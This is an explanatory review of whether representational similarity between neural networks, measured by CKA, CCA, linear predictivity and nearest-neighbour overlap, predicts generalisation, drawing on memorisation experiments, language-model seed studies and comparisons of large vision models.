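# Whether representational alignment between neural networks predicts better generalisation

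## What does it mean for two networks to agree, and to generalise?

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Training adjusts the layers' weights, which are numbers, until the last layer gives the right answers. For each input, a hidden layer (one between the input and output) produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is the network's representation of that input. Two networks trained separately can still arrange the same inputs similarly, with dogs close to wolves and both far from lorries. Representational alignment, or agreement for short, is how similar these arrangements are.

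Several groups have reported that the networks that agree most also make the fewest mistakes on new data. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) suggested that agreement might let researchers predict a network's accuracy without setting aside test data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) went further and proposed that networks converge on one shared representation of the world as they improve. How far the link holds depends a good deal on what "agree", "generalise" and "predict" mean, and the literature uses all three words loosely.

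### Why neurons do not match one to one

The activations of a hidden layer with $p$ neurons on $n$ inputs form an $n \times p$ matrix $X$. Row $i$ is the representation of input $i$, and column $j$ contains neuron $j$'s responses to all the inputs. A second network given the same inputs produces an $n \times q$ matrix $Y$. Row $i$ corresponds to the same input in both matrices, but the columns have no such correspondence.

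The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If you shuffle the neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function. The scale of a neuron's output can be arbitrary too. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero in place of any negative value, and doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. A layer's activations $X$ can also be rotated if the next layer's weights $W$ are adjusted to match. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums $XW$, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that these stay the same if $X$ is replaced with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, including a rotation.

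Experiments support this, though not completely. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random starting weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. When the researchers paired each first-layer neuron in one network with its best match in another, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some features appeared in both networks and others in only one. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reports less agreement, with almost no matches between individual neurons or small sets of neurons.

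Still, the axes are not entirely arbitrary. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that copies of one small image classifier, started from different random seeds, matched better neuron by neuron than after a rotation, and that the match got steadily worse as the rotation grew. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, offer a possible reason. A network's symmetries depend on its architecture, and those of ReLU networks may single out individual neurons over arbitrary mixtures of them. A measure that ignores rotation therefore discards real information. Most researchers accept this loss because a measure sensitive to rotation would count two networks as different even when the next layer could extract the same information from both.

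### The measures

A measure of agreement computes one number from $X$ and $Y$. It is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to a representation leaves the number unchanged. Measures differ mainly in which transformations they are invariant to. In the formulas below, every column of $X$ and $Y$ has its mean subtracted.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of neurons in one network and the weighted sum in the other that correlate best:

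$$\rho_1=\max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\;Yv).$$

CCA then finds the next best pair of sums that is uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and repeats this until it has $c=\min(p,q)$ correlations. The usual score is their average, $\bar\rho=\frac{1}{c}\sum_i\rho_i$. The score doesn't change if either network's activations are shifted or put through any invertible linear transformation, such as reordering, rotation or unequal stretching.

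A similarity measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear map treats too many representations as equivalent. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as inputs. With $n$ inputs and at least $n$ neurons, a linear map can turn one full-rank arrangement of the $n$ points into any other, so the measure cannot distinguish them. Wide layers are common enough for this to be a practical problem.

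Morcos and colleagues found a different fault. During training, many of the canonical correlations went on changing long after the network's performance had settled, which suggests that those directions were noise, yet the plain average counts them in full. Their projection-weighted CCA replaces it with

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\lvert\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\rvert,$$

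where $x_j$ is the column of activations for neuron $j$ in the first network and $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum $Xw_i$, scaled to length one. A direction counts for more if more of the first network's activity lies along it. The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score. It ignores any invertible linear transformation of the second network, but in the first only reordering, uniform scaling and shifts. Morcos and colleagues report the distance $1-\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}$, so in their results a low number means agreement.

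Another approach compares networks without matching their neurons. It uses each network's representational similarity matrix, a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs. With inner products as the similarity, the matrix is $S_X=XX^{\top}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$. Correlations or distances can be used instead. For $n$ inputs, the table is $n$ by $n$ however many neurons the layer has, and reordering, rotating or reflecting the neurons doesn't change any of the inner products. Neuroscientists adopted such tables early because, as *Representational geometry* explains, comparing them removes the need to work out which voxel of a brain scan corresponds to which unit of a model, which comparing activity patterns directly would require.

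Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, is the cosine of the angle between two such tables, each treated as one long vector:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It does not change under reordering, rotation, reflection, shifts or uniform scaling. Unequal stretching can change it, because directions along which the inputs spread widely count for more. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that, as a result, duplicating some of the neurons can alter the score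 even though it adds no information.

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures by training ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different seeds and checking whether each layer's most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA and 1.4% for average CCA. The gap was much smaller for Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, where every measure did reasonably well. The test relies on the plausible assumption that layers at the same depth should be the most alike, and it does not show whether a measure can predict a network's error.

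Linear predictivity asks how well a linear regression can reconstruct one representation from the other. In its simplest form it is the share of variance explained,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert Y-XB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}.$$

This measure is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of the predictor $X$, but only by rotation, reflection, reordering and uniform scaling of the target $Y$ (once the columns are centred, shifts make no difference on either side). It is asymmetric, so a rich representation may predict a poor one well but not the reverse. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) describes the version common in neuroscience, which adds a penalty on large regression weights and scores the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out inputs. The penalty reduces overfitting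 but loses some of the invariance.

The mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour score uses the least information of all. For each input $i$, let $N_k^X(i)$ be the set of the $k$ other inputs closest to it in the first network, and $N_k^Y(i)$ the same for the second. The score is the average overlap:

$$m_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\right\rvert.$$

The score uses only the identity of each input's neighbours, not their distances, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses. It therefore ignores rotation, reordering, uniform scaling and any distortion that leaves each input with the same neighbours. It also ignores shifts if one measures straight-line distance, but not if one first scales every representation to length one, as Huh and colleagues do. The score depends on $k$ and on the number of inputs, $n$. *Back into Plato's Cave*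 (2026) notes that it rises to 1 for any pair of networks as $k$ approaches the size of the whole set. Gröger, Wen and Brbić show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that the expected score for unrelated representations is $k/(n-1)$. They correct for such baselines by null calibration, which compares a score with those obtained after shuffling how inputs are paired across the two networks. Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours among about 1,000 inputs, where chance gives roughly 0.01.

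### Six points on a line

How far can the measures diverge? Suppose each network has a single neuron, so that its representation of an input is a position on a line, and give both networks six inputs:

| Input | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

Both networks form two tight clusters about 100 apart. Inside each cluster, two inputs have traded places.

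With one neuron per network, linear CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two rows of numbers. Once we subtract the mean, which is the same in both networks, the sum of squares is 15,009.3 for each network and the sum of products is 15,001.3, so the correlation is 0.9995 and CKA is 0.999. CCA, which here equals the correlation, is 0.9995. Both values are high because the distance between the clusters, on which the networks agree, accounts for nearly all of the variance.

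With nearest neighbours at $k=1$, the nearest inputs to a, b and c are b, a and b respectively in network A, and c, c and a in network B. The other cluster follows the same pattern, so none of the six inputs has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, and the score is 0, below the 0.2 expected by chance. With $k=2$ the score is 1, because each input's two nearest neighbours are the rest of its cluster in both networks.

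The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. If one network places three close pairs of inputs at 0, 1, 100, 101, 200, 201, and the other places the same inputs, in the same order, at 0, 1, 200, 201, 100, 101, then every input keeps its nearest neighbour. The nearest-neighbour score at $k=1$ is perfect, but CKA is 0.25.

Both numbers are correct. The two networks in the table would perform equally well on a task that only requires separating {a, b, c} from {d, e, f}, and CKA reflects that. They would perform differently on a task that depends on which input is most similar to a. Calling networks "more aligned" therefore means little without specifying the measure and, for neighbour scores, the value of $k$.

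The choice of measure also matters for real networks. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and saw only a very weak trend. They switched to a nearest-neighbour score because they considered CKA too strict, as it counts exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they restricted a CKA-like score to smaller and smaller neighbourhoods, the trend between language and vision models became clearer. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) concludes that performance is linked to similarity only under the nearest-neighbour score. That may be a little strong, since Huh and colleagues also found that most measures ranked pairs of vision models in much the same order. Results differ more between measures when one network takes images and the other takes text.

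### What counts as generalising

Test error is a network's error on new data from the same source as its training data. If $P$ is that source and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer, the test error of a network $f$ is the average penalty

$$E_{\mathrm{test}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

which researchers estimate on labelled examples that they kept out of training. Test accuracy, the share of right answers, is the same thing turned round when every mistake costs one point.

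Out-of-distribution generalisation is performance on data that differ systematically from the training data. Bo and colleagues separate two cases. In the first, the labels stay the same but the images change, as with pictures in which an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another. In the second, the task changes and there are new labels to learn. Researchers then usually freeze the network and train only a simple classifier on its representation. Huh and colleagues tested vision models this way on 19 classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if a model reached 80% of the best model's performance on it.

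A classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them can have low test error and still fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Evidence that agreement goes with low test error is therefore not by itself evidence that agreement goes with good performance in new conditions. A network can also score well on many new tasks without having low error on the original one.

Generalisation concerns whether a network's outputs are right, whereas functional agreement concerns whether two networks give the same outputs, right or wrong. Functional agreement also differs from representational alignment. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn that one cannot in general expect the two to correlate, because networks with dissimilar representations can give similar outputs, and networks whose representations are similar by a given measure can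 give different ones. Bo and colleagues compared measures across 19 vision models and found that linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining gap, most closely tracked similarities in the models' classifications. Linear predictivity, which neuroscientists favour, did only moderately well.

### Who is compared with whom

The narrowest comparison is between networks that differ only in their random seed. Any disagreement then comes from chance in the starting weights or in the order of the training data. Li and colleagues compared networks this way, as did Kornblith and colleagues in their layer-matching test.

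Comparisons across architectures are less controlled, because models that differ in design usually also differ in training data and objective. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models, ranging from small networks trained on synthetic images to very large Transformers, and included one network with random weights. If the good models in such a collection agree, the cause could be their quality, their size or the training photographs they share.

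Networks that take different types of data can't be given the same input, so researchers use paired inputs. For example, row $i$ of $X$ comes from an image and row $i$ of $Y$ from its caption. The formulas stay the same, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) sets out for both CKA and the neighbour score.

A network can also be compared with a brain or a person. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines alignment broadly enough to cover all of these cases, and gives the example of comparing electrode recordings from a macaque with brain scans of a human looking at the same images. For people, researchers often have only behavioural data, such as ratings of how similar two pictures are or choices of the odd one out among three. A low alignment score with a brain or a person may reflect noisy recordings or poorly chosen questions.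 This problem hardly arises between two networks, because every activation is available.

A different quantity goes by almost the same name. What Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, call representation alignment involves one network and a vector $y$ of target labels. They take the singular vectors $u_i$ of the representation matrix, which are the main patterns of variation across inputs, with sizes $\sigma_i$, and add up how much of the label vector lies along the large ones:

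$$\mathrm{Alignment}(X,y,\tau)=\sum_{i:\ \sigma_i\ge\tau}(u_i^{\top}y)^2.$$

A high value means that the labels follow the network's dominant directions, which makes them quick to learn. The formula involves only one network. Imani and colleagues also saw this alignment emerge in a network they trained on shuffled labels, where there was nothing to generalise. "Value alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, is a separate subject.

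### Three meanings of "predicts"

The weakest claim is that groups of networks that agree more have lower average error. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of image classifiers of increasing width and found a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and the CCA distance within a group. But the wider networks agreed more and scored higher, so width could produce the whole pattern. A group average also can't be used to identify the best network in the group.

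A stronger claim is that a single model's agreement with a reference predicts that model's error. The reference can be one chosen model or the rest of a collection. Huh and colleagues compared language models with DINOv2, a vision model, and found that those that agreed with it more did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. To be useful for prediction, such a relation should hold for models that weren't used to find it, and should improve on predictions made from model size alone.

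The strongest claim is that raising agreement causes error to fall. A correlation can't establish this, however high. Testing it requires changing a network's representations and then measuring its error, which is why Muttenthaler and colleagues treat increasing alignment as a separate aim from measuring it. In knowledge distillation, for example, engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. The choice of network to imitate matters, because two copies of the same untrained network agree perfectly even though neither can classify images.

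## Do networks that generalise agree more than networks that memorise?

The claim that networks which agree more also generalise better goes back to a 2018 paper by Morcos and colleagues, who ran three experiments on image classifiers. They compared networks that had learned real labels with networks that had memorised random ones, then varied network width, and finally varied the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). The label and width results suggested the link, but the learning rate results fit it poorly. Morcos and colleagues did not connect the two findings.

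All the classifiers were convolutional networks, whose layers consist of filters that each scan the whole image for a pattern. They were trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

### True labels against random labels

A large enough network can learn the label of every training image in CIFAR-10 even when the labels have been shuffled, so that a frog may be labelled "truck". No rule connects the images to the shuffled labels, so the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images.

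Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on the true labels and five on shuffled ones, all to nearly zero training loss. The five memorising networks received the same shuffled labels, so different targets could not explain any disagreement among them. The researchers computed the projection-weighted CCA distance between every pair of networks, layer by layer, on the training images.

In the early layers, all pairs of networks were about equally close, whichever labels they had learned. The paper attributes this to early filters detecting edges and similar features, which any labelling of photographs requires. In the later layers, the generalising networks were clearly closer to one another than the memorising networks were. Two memorising networks were as far from each other as either was from a generalising network, so learning the same random labels had not brought them closer together.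 The generalising networks still differed from one another, with distances well above zero in the later layers.

At the output, networks within each group agreed almost perfectly on the training images. This was inevitable because they had fit the same labels. On test images, only the generalising networks gave similar outputs.

The plain CCA average also showed the broad pattern, but it did not show the generalising networks growing more alike again in the last two layers. Cosine and Euclidean distance, which depend on how the neurons happen to line up, showed no difference between the groups.

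The memorising networks were at chance on new data, unlike any useful classifier, so the result doesn't show whether networks with 5% error agree with each other more than networks with 10% error do. Random labels also change the network in other ways. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which trained several kinds of network on true and random labels, reports that random labels leave the inner layers with much higher rank, so they use more independent directions. Some of the extra distance between memorising networks may come from having more directions to match.

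A network that memorises its training labels can still learn more about the true labels than its test score suggests. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the true labels can be predicted with considerable accuracy from such a network's hidden layers, without changing any of its weights.

### Later experiments with random labels

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, approached the question through the order in which networks learn. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they computed the share of $N$ networks that classified it correctly after $e$ passes through the training data:

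$$\mathrm{TPa}^e(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_i^e(x)=y\big].$$

If the networks learn images in the same order, the share of networks that classify an image correctly is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every image at any point in training. If they learn independently, the shares cluster around the average accuracy. This comparison accounts for the agreement that accurate networks show just by being right.

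With true labels on photographs of small mammals, the shares formed two peaks, near 0 and 1, but with shuffled labels the shares from 100 networks formed a single peak. The researchers scored how clearly the shares formed two peaks, with lower scores meaning clearer peaks. The scores were at most 0.22 with true labels and at least 1.07 with shuffled ones.

Hacohen and colleagues also found cases where networks generalise without a shared order. They generated artificial images of striped patches in 12 overlapping classes and trained 100 networks on them. The networks learned the classes successfully but in different orders, and the two peaks returned only partly, at the end of training. They could not find a real dataset with the same property, so the shared order may come from something that natural datasets have in common.

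The most direct update is from October 2026. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 with one fixed set of random labels, and 20 with random pixels in place of the photographs. They measured how far the networks' predicted probabilities differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

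Here $p_m$ is the distribution over the ten classes that network $m$ predicts for an image, $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions over all $M$ networks, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The divergence is zero when all the networks predict the same distribution and large when they confidently favour different classes.

The divergence between networks trained on true labels stayed low on both training and test images. Networks trained on random labels diverged for a while, then converged almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, their confidence and their disagreement both kept growing. When only the starting weights varied, a network was equally likely to give a test image any of the ten labels.

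If memorising networks all stored the same table of images and labels, gave each new image the label of its closest training image, and judged closeness the same way, they would agree on new images. They disagreed, so the networks don't all memorise in this way. The networks trained on random pixels disagreed about as much as equally confident networks choosing classes independently. Those trained on real photographs with random labels disagreed somewhat less, so they do seem to have something in common.

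Attri and Guth thus confirm the part of the 2018 result about outputs, with more networks and a different architecture, but they did not compare hidden layers. The broadest repetition for hidden layers is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that applies 24 similarity measures to the last hidden layer of image, language and graph networks. One of its tests groups networks by the share of randomised labels, with five networks in each group, and checks whether pairs from the same group score as more similar than pairs from different groups.

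A measure that separates the groups perfectly scores 1. With three groups of five, 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group, so a measure that ranked pairs at random would score about 0.29. A measure should score poorly on this test if memorising networks are as far from one another as from generalising ones, as in the 2018 experiment.

| Measure | ResNet-18 (images) | BERT (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|
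| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Cosine similarity after rotation | 0.45 | 0.99 |

For BERT, a language model further trained to classify film reviews, projection-weighted CCA does no better than chance at separating the groups, as expected from the 2018 result. Cosine similarity after rotation separates them almost perfectly, so these memorising networks had something in common that CCA did not detect. That may be partly an artefact, because the random labels came from a new set of five, while the reviews have only two real classes.

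CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap both perfectly separate the image networks by whether 0%, 50% or 75% of their training labels were randomised. This appears to contradict the 2018 result, but partial label noise differs from pure memorisation because every network could still learn some real patterns. The claim that memorising networks are no closer to one another than to generalising ones therefore holds for some measures and networks but not others. The test does not directly compare agreement within the generalising group to agreement within the memorising group.

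Image generators show that networks that memorise can also agree on new inputs. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) describes two such models, trained on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs, that generated nearly identical faces until they began to memorise. Agreement went with generalisation there, as in the classifiers. But *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes earlier work in which different models given the same noise often produced very similar images, both when they generalised and when they memorised.

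A likely reason is that a memorising generator has one of its training pictures as the target for any noise it receives, so two generators trained on the same pictures can agree on every input. A classifier that has memorised random labels has no target for a new photograph, so its starting weights determine its answer.

### Width and the validation set

Morcos and colleagues next trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter of the default number of filters in each layer to seven times the default. The last convolutional layer ranged from 128 filters to 3,584, so they compared the networks using 128 filters drawn at random from that layer in each one. They noted that this should, if anything, make the wide networks look less similar to each other, because it discards a larger share of their filters.

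The CCA distance still fell, from about 0.47 among the narrowest networks to 0.28 among the widest. Test accuracy rose with width, which produced the correlation of −0.96 mentioned earlier. The distances came from training images alone, hence the suggestion that agreement could replace a validation set, the labelled examples that engineers hold back to check a network's progress.

There were two reasons to expect wide networks to agree. The first was the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a larger network is more likely to contain a small subnetwork whose starting weights happen to suit the task. Two large networks would then be more likely to contain the same subnetwork. The second was a mathematical result about infinitely wide networks, in which each neuron behaves like a random draw from one fixed distribution. With enough draws, two layers contain the same information and the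 CCA distance between them goes to zero.

The second idea is that networks can agree simply because they are wide. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes this point for simplified networks with random features, which converge because, by the law of large numbers, averages over many random neurons are nearly the same in every network. Width could then raise agreement even in networks that have learned nothing.

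In a control for this, the distance between untrained networks fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63 as width increased, so most of the effect appears during training. But if the control used 128 filters from each network, as all the paper's comparisons reportedly did, it would hardly show an effect that depends on having thousands of neurons. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) also finds, using a different measure on synthetic data, that wider trained networks have more similar representations and that the distances vary less from pair to pair.

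Even if training causes the whole effect, width could still drive both agreement and accuracy. Agreement could replace a validation set only if it showed which networks generalise better when their widths don't already predict this. The experiment can't test that, because its groups share one architecture, one dataset and one learning rate.

Klabunde and colleagues held width fixed, trained ten copies of each network from different seeds, and tested whether pairs with more similar representations also had closer test accuracies. For ResNet-18, the rank correlation was −0.02 with projection-weighted CCA and 0.36 with CKA. For BERT, it was −0.33 with projection-weighted CCA, meaning that pairs with more similar representations by this measure had slightly less similar accuracies, and −0.06 with CKA. This only partly tests the 2018 proposal, because two equally bad networks also have equal accuracy,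 and copies of one network differ so little that there isn't much to predict. But the results give no sign that projection-weighted CCA helps predict accuracy once the architecture is fixed.

In the same year, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) put a rival predictor, robustness to the loss of filters, to a harder test in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They switched off more and more of a network's filters and recorded how quickly its training accuracy fell. Networks that had memorised random labels were more fragile than networks that had learned true ones. The researchers then trained 192 networks with 96 combinations of settings, including different learning rates and batch sizes, and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between this robustness and test accuracy.

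When they used robustness to choose among 48 of these combinations, they picked one of the best five 83% of the time, but the single best only 13% of the time. On average, the chosen combination's accuracy was about one percentage point below the best available. The 2018 paper did not test the CCA proposal in this way. The proposal would also require more computation, because measuring agreement requires several trained networks for every setting.

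### Language models from several seeds

Language models can be used to check whether larger networks also agree more outside image classification. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five random seeds at each size. It compared the probabilities the models gave to the next token (a word or piece of a word), so its results concern functional agreement. It measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models predict the same distribution.

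Late in training, the larger models grew more alike, and the largest did so fastest. The smallest models finished about as different from each other as they had started. This fits the width experiment, but the same reservation applies, because size also improves the models in other ways.

During part of training, however, the models agreed less as they improved. Between about steps 16 and 256, they learned how common each word is and quickly came to agree. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context, and models from different seeds diverged sharply even though every model's predictions kept improving. After that, the larger models slowly converged again. There is essentially one way to match word frequencies, but the models evidently began to use context in different ways.

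Agreement on answers to test questions shows a similar rise and fall. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the additional Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each size. They measured how often models from different seeds chose the same multiple-choice answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Most of the gain in accuracy came after step 1,000, when agreement was falling or flat.

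van der Wal and colleagues also conclude that the models' representations remain similar across seeds. Their evidence is that simple classifiers trained on the representations, for tasks such as identifying parts of speech, did about equally well whichever seed they used. That shows the models hold similar amounts of linguistic information. It doesn't show that their representations are aligned.

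### Two hundred networks of the same width

For their last comparison of image classifiers, Morcos and colleagues reused 200 networks from the study of switched-off filters. All had the same architecture, and therefore the same width, and were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with true labels, so every network had learned to generalise to some extent. They differed in their starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues had varied "to ensure diverse generalization performance".

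The networks' eighth-layer representations formed five clusters by CCA distance, one of them very different from the other four. The clusters corresponded to the learning rates. Yet all the networks had reached similar training loss, and many from different clusters had similar test accuracy.

When the researchers plotted each network's test error against its robustness to losing filters, they found almost exactly the same five clusters as with CCA. This method does not compare representations, so the clusters are not an artefact of CCA.

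If two networks can reach the same accuracy with clearly different representations, low agreement between them is no evidence that either generalises badly. It may only mean that they were trained with different learning rates. A network's score would also depend on which network it was compared with, since it would agree well with one from its own cluster and poorly with an equally accurate one from another. This doesn't refute the width result, because groups of networks with the same learning rate might still agree more when they are more accurate. The paper does not report whether the tightest clusters were also the most accurate.

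*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) also found that networks can match in accuracy while their representations differ. The two networks in each of 20 pairs had different training histories, then went through the same final phase of training. In 16 pairs, they reached matching accuracy within 10,000 updates of that phase. They still disagreed on about 3% of predictions, and a measure of the difference between their hidden layers remained clearly above zero.

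## Among large pretrained models, do the better ones agree more?

Most of the image classifiers in the last section shared an architecture and a training set. Large pretrained models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, differ in architecture, data, objective and size. If the better ones still agree more, the link extends beyond near-copies of one small network. But these differences also create more ways for quality and agreement to rise together without either depending on the other.

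Huh and colleagues made the best-known case for the link in 2024, with one experiment on vision models and another that compared vision models with language models.

### Strong and weak vision models

In the first experiment, the researchers rated the 78 vision models by how many of the 19 classification tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) they solved, with at most 10,000 training examples per task. They grouped the models by this count and averaged the nearest-neighbour scores between models in the same group. They computed the scores on 1,000 photographs from a separate dataset of places.

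Huh and colleagues found that models that solved more tasks agreed more with the others in their group, while weak models differed from one another. They had first seen only a very weak trend with CKA, and it was weak even among models that take the same kind of input.

Only 17 of the 78 models are vision Transformers, the group that includes the large, widely used models. One is a network with random weights, and the other 60 are ResNets, an older convolutional design, trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of one image and different representations to different images. Between them, the ResNets were trained on dozens of datasets, many of them synthetic.

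A ResNet trained on one sort of synthetic image would probably do badly on VTAB and also disagree with a ResNet trained on another sort. The large Transformers were mostly trained on photographs. Much of the trend could therefore come from similar training data. A cleaner test would compare good and bad models trained on the same photographs.

### Language models and pictures

The second experiment paired 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions and used the nearest-neighbour score to measure whether similar images had similar captions. For every pair of models, the researchers compared all pairs of layers and kept the highest score. They rated each language model by its bits per byte on web text, the average number of bits it uses to encode one byte, which is lower for models that predict text better.

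The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. The highest score was 0.16, against about 0.01 by chance, which means that an image and its caption shared only 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether such a score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

CLIP models, trained to match images with captions, agreed with the language models more than other vision models did. Versions trained further to classify ImageNet photographs agreed less, so training for one task can lower agreement.

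Accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which models pick the most sensible continuation of a described situation, rose linearly as agreement with DINOv2 increased. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, accuracy instead stayed low until agreement was fairly high and then climbed steeply.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues quantified these trends in *Back into Plato's Cave* by re-testing 19 of the original language models. Agreement with DINOv2 accounted for about 75% of the variance in HellaSwag scores (a correlation of roughly 0.87), but only 34% of the variance in GSM8K scores. When they replaced the nearest-neighbour score with a calibrated form of CKA, the shares fell to 21% and 5%.

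### Vision models ranked by ImageNet accuracy

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, came closer to the cleaner test. Most of their models were ConvNeXts, convolutional networks that share one basic design and come in many sizes. They rated each model by its accuracy on ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and reduced each representation to its 300 main directions. They measured agreement by linear predictivity, averaging the scores for predicting each model's representation from the other's.

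When the researchers grouped the models by accuracy, average agreement within a group rose steadily from the least accurate group to the most accurate. They then measured each model's agreement with the most accurate model in the collection. Models that agreed more with it were more accurate. The relation weakened slightly but stayed significant when they pooled 51 models from four families: 20 ConvNeXts, 20 ResNets, 8 ResMLPs (which use neither convolution nor attention) and 3 vision Transformers.

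The reference, however, is a ConvNeXt. Agreement was much higher within families than between them, and the ConvNeXts were also the most accurate family, so pooling the families would produce a correlation between agreement and accuracy even if the two were unrelated within every family. But Yu and colleagues also found that among ResNets alone, the better models were closer to the ConvNeXt reference, which family differences can't explain.

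Some of the models are even more closely related, because the collection includes several versions of the same pretrained network that developers fine-tuned, or trained further, in different ways. One appears to differ from the reference model only in taking images 320 pixels wide rather than 384. Such models agree partly because they started from the same weights. If near-copies are more common among the accurate models, they would raise the average agreement among those models.

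Model size is the most serious alternative explanation for the correlation between agreement and accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' analysis of scale, the logarithm of parameter count correlated at 0.95 with accuracy and at 0.51 with agreement. If size were the only link between agreement and accuracy, they would still correlate at about 0.95 × 0.51 = 0.48. Yu and colleagues describe the observed correlation as strong, but they do not report how much of it remains among models of equal size. Models pretrained on larger datasets also tended to have higher agreement and accuracy.

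### Local intrinsic dimension

Yu and colleagues propose that one geometric property, local intrinsic dimension, accounts for these correlations. It is the number of independent directions in which representations vary within a small neighbourhood. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has a local intrinsic dimension of two even though it occupies three-dimensional space.

To estimate the dimension at a point, let $r_j$ be the distance from that point to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. The estimate $\hat d$ from $K$ neighbours is given by

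$$\frac{1}{\hat d}=\ln r_K-\frac{\ln r_1+\dots+\ln r_{K-1}}{K-1}.$$

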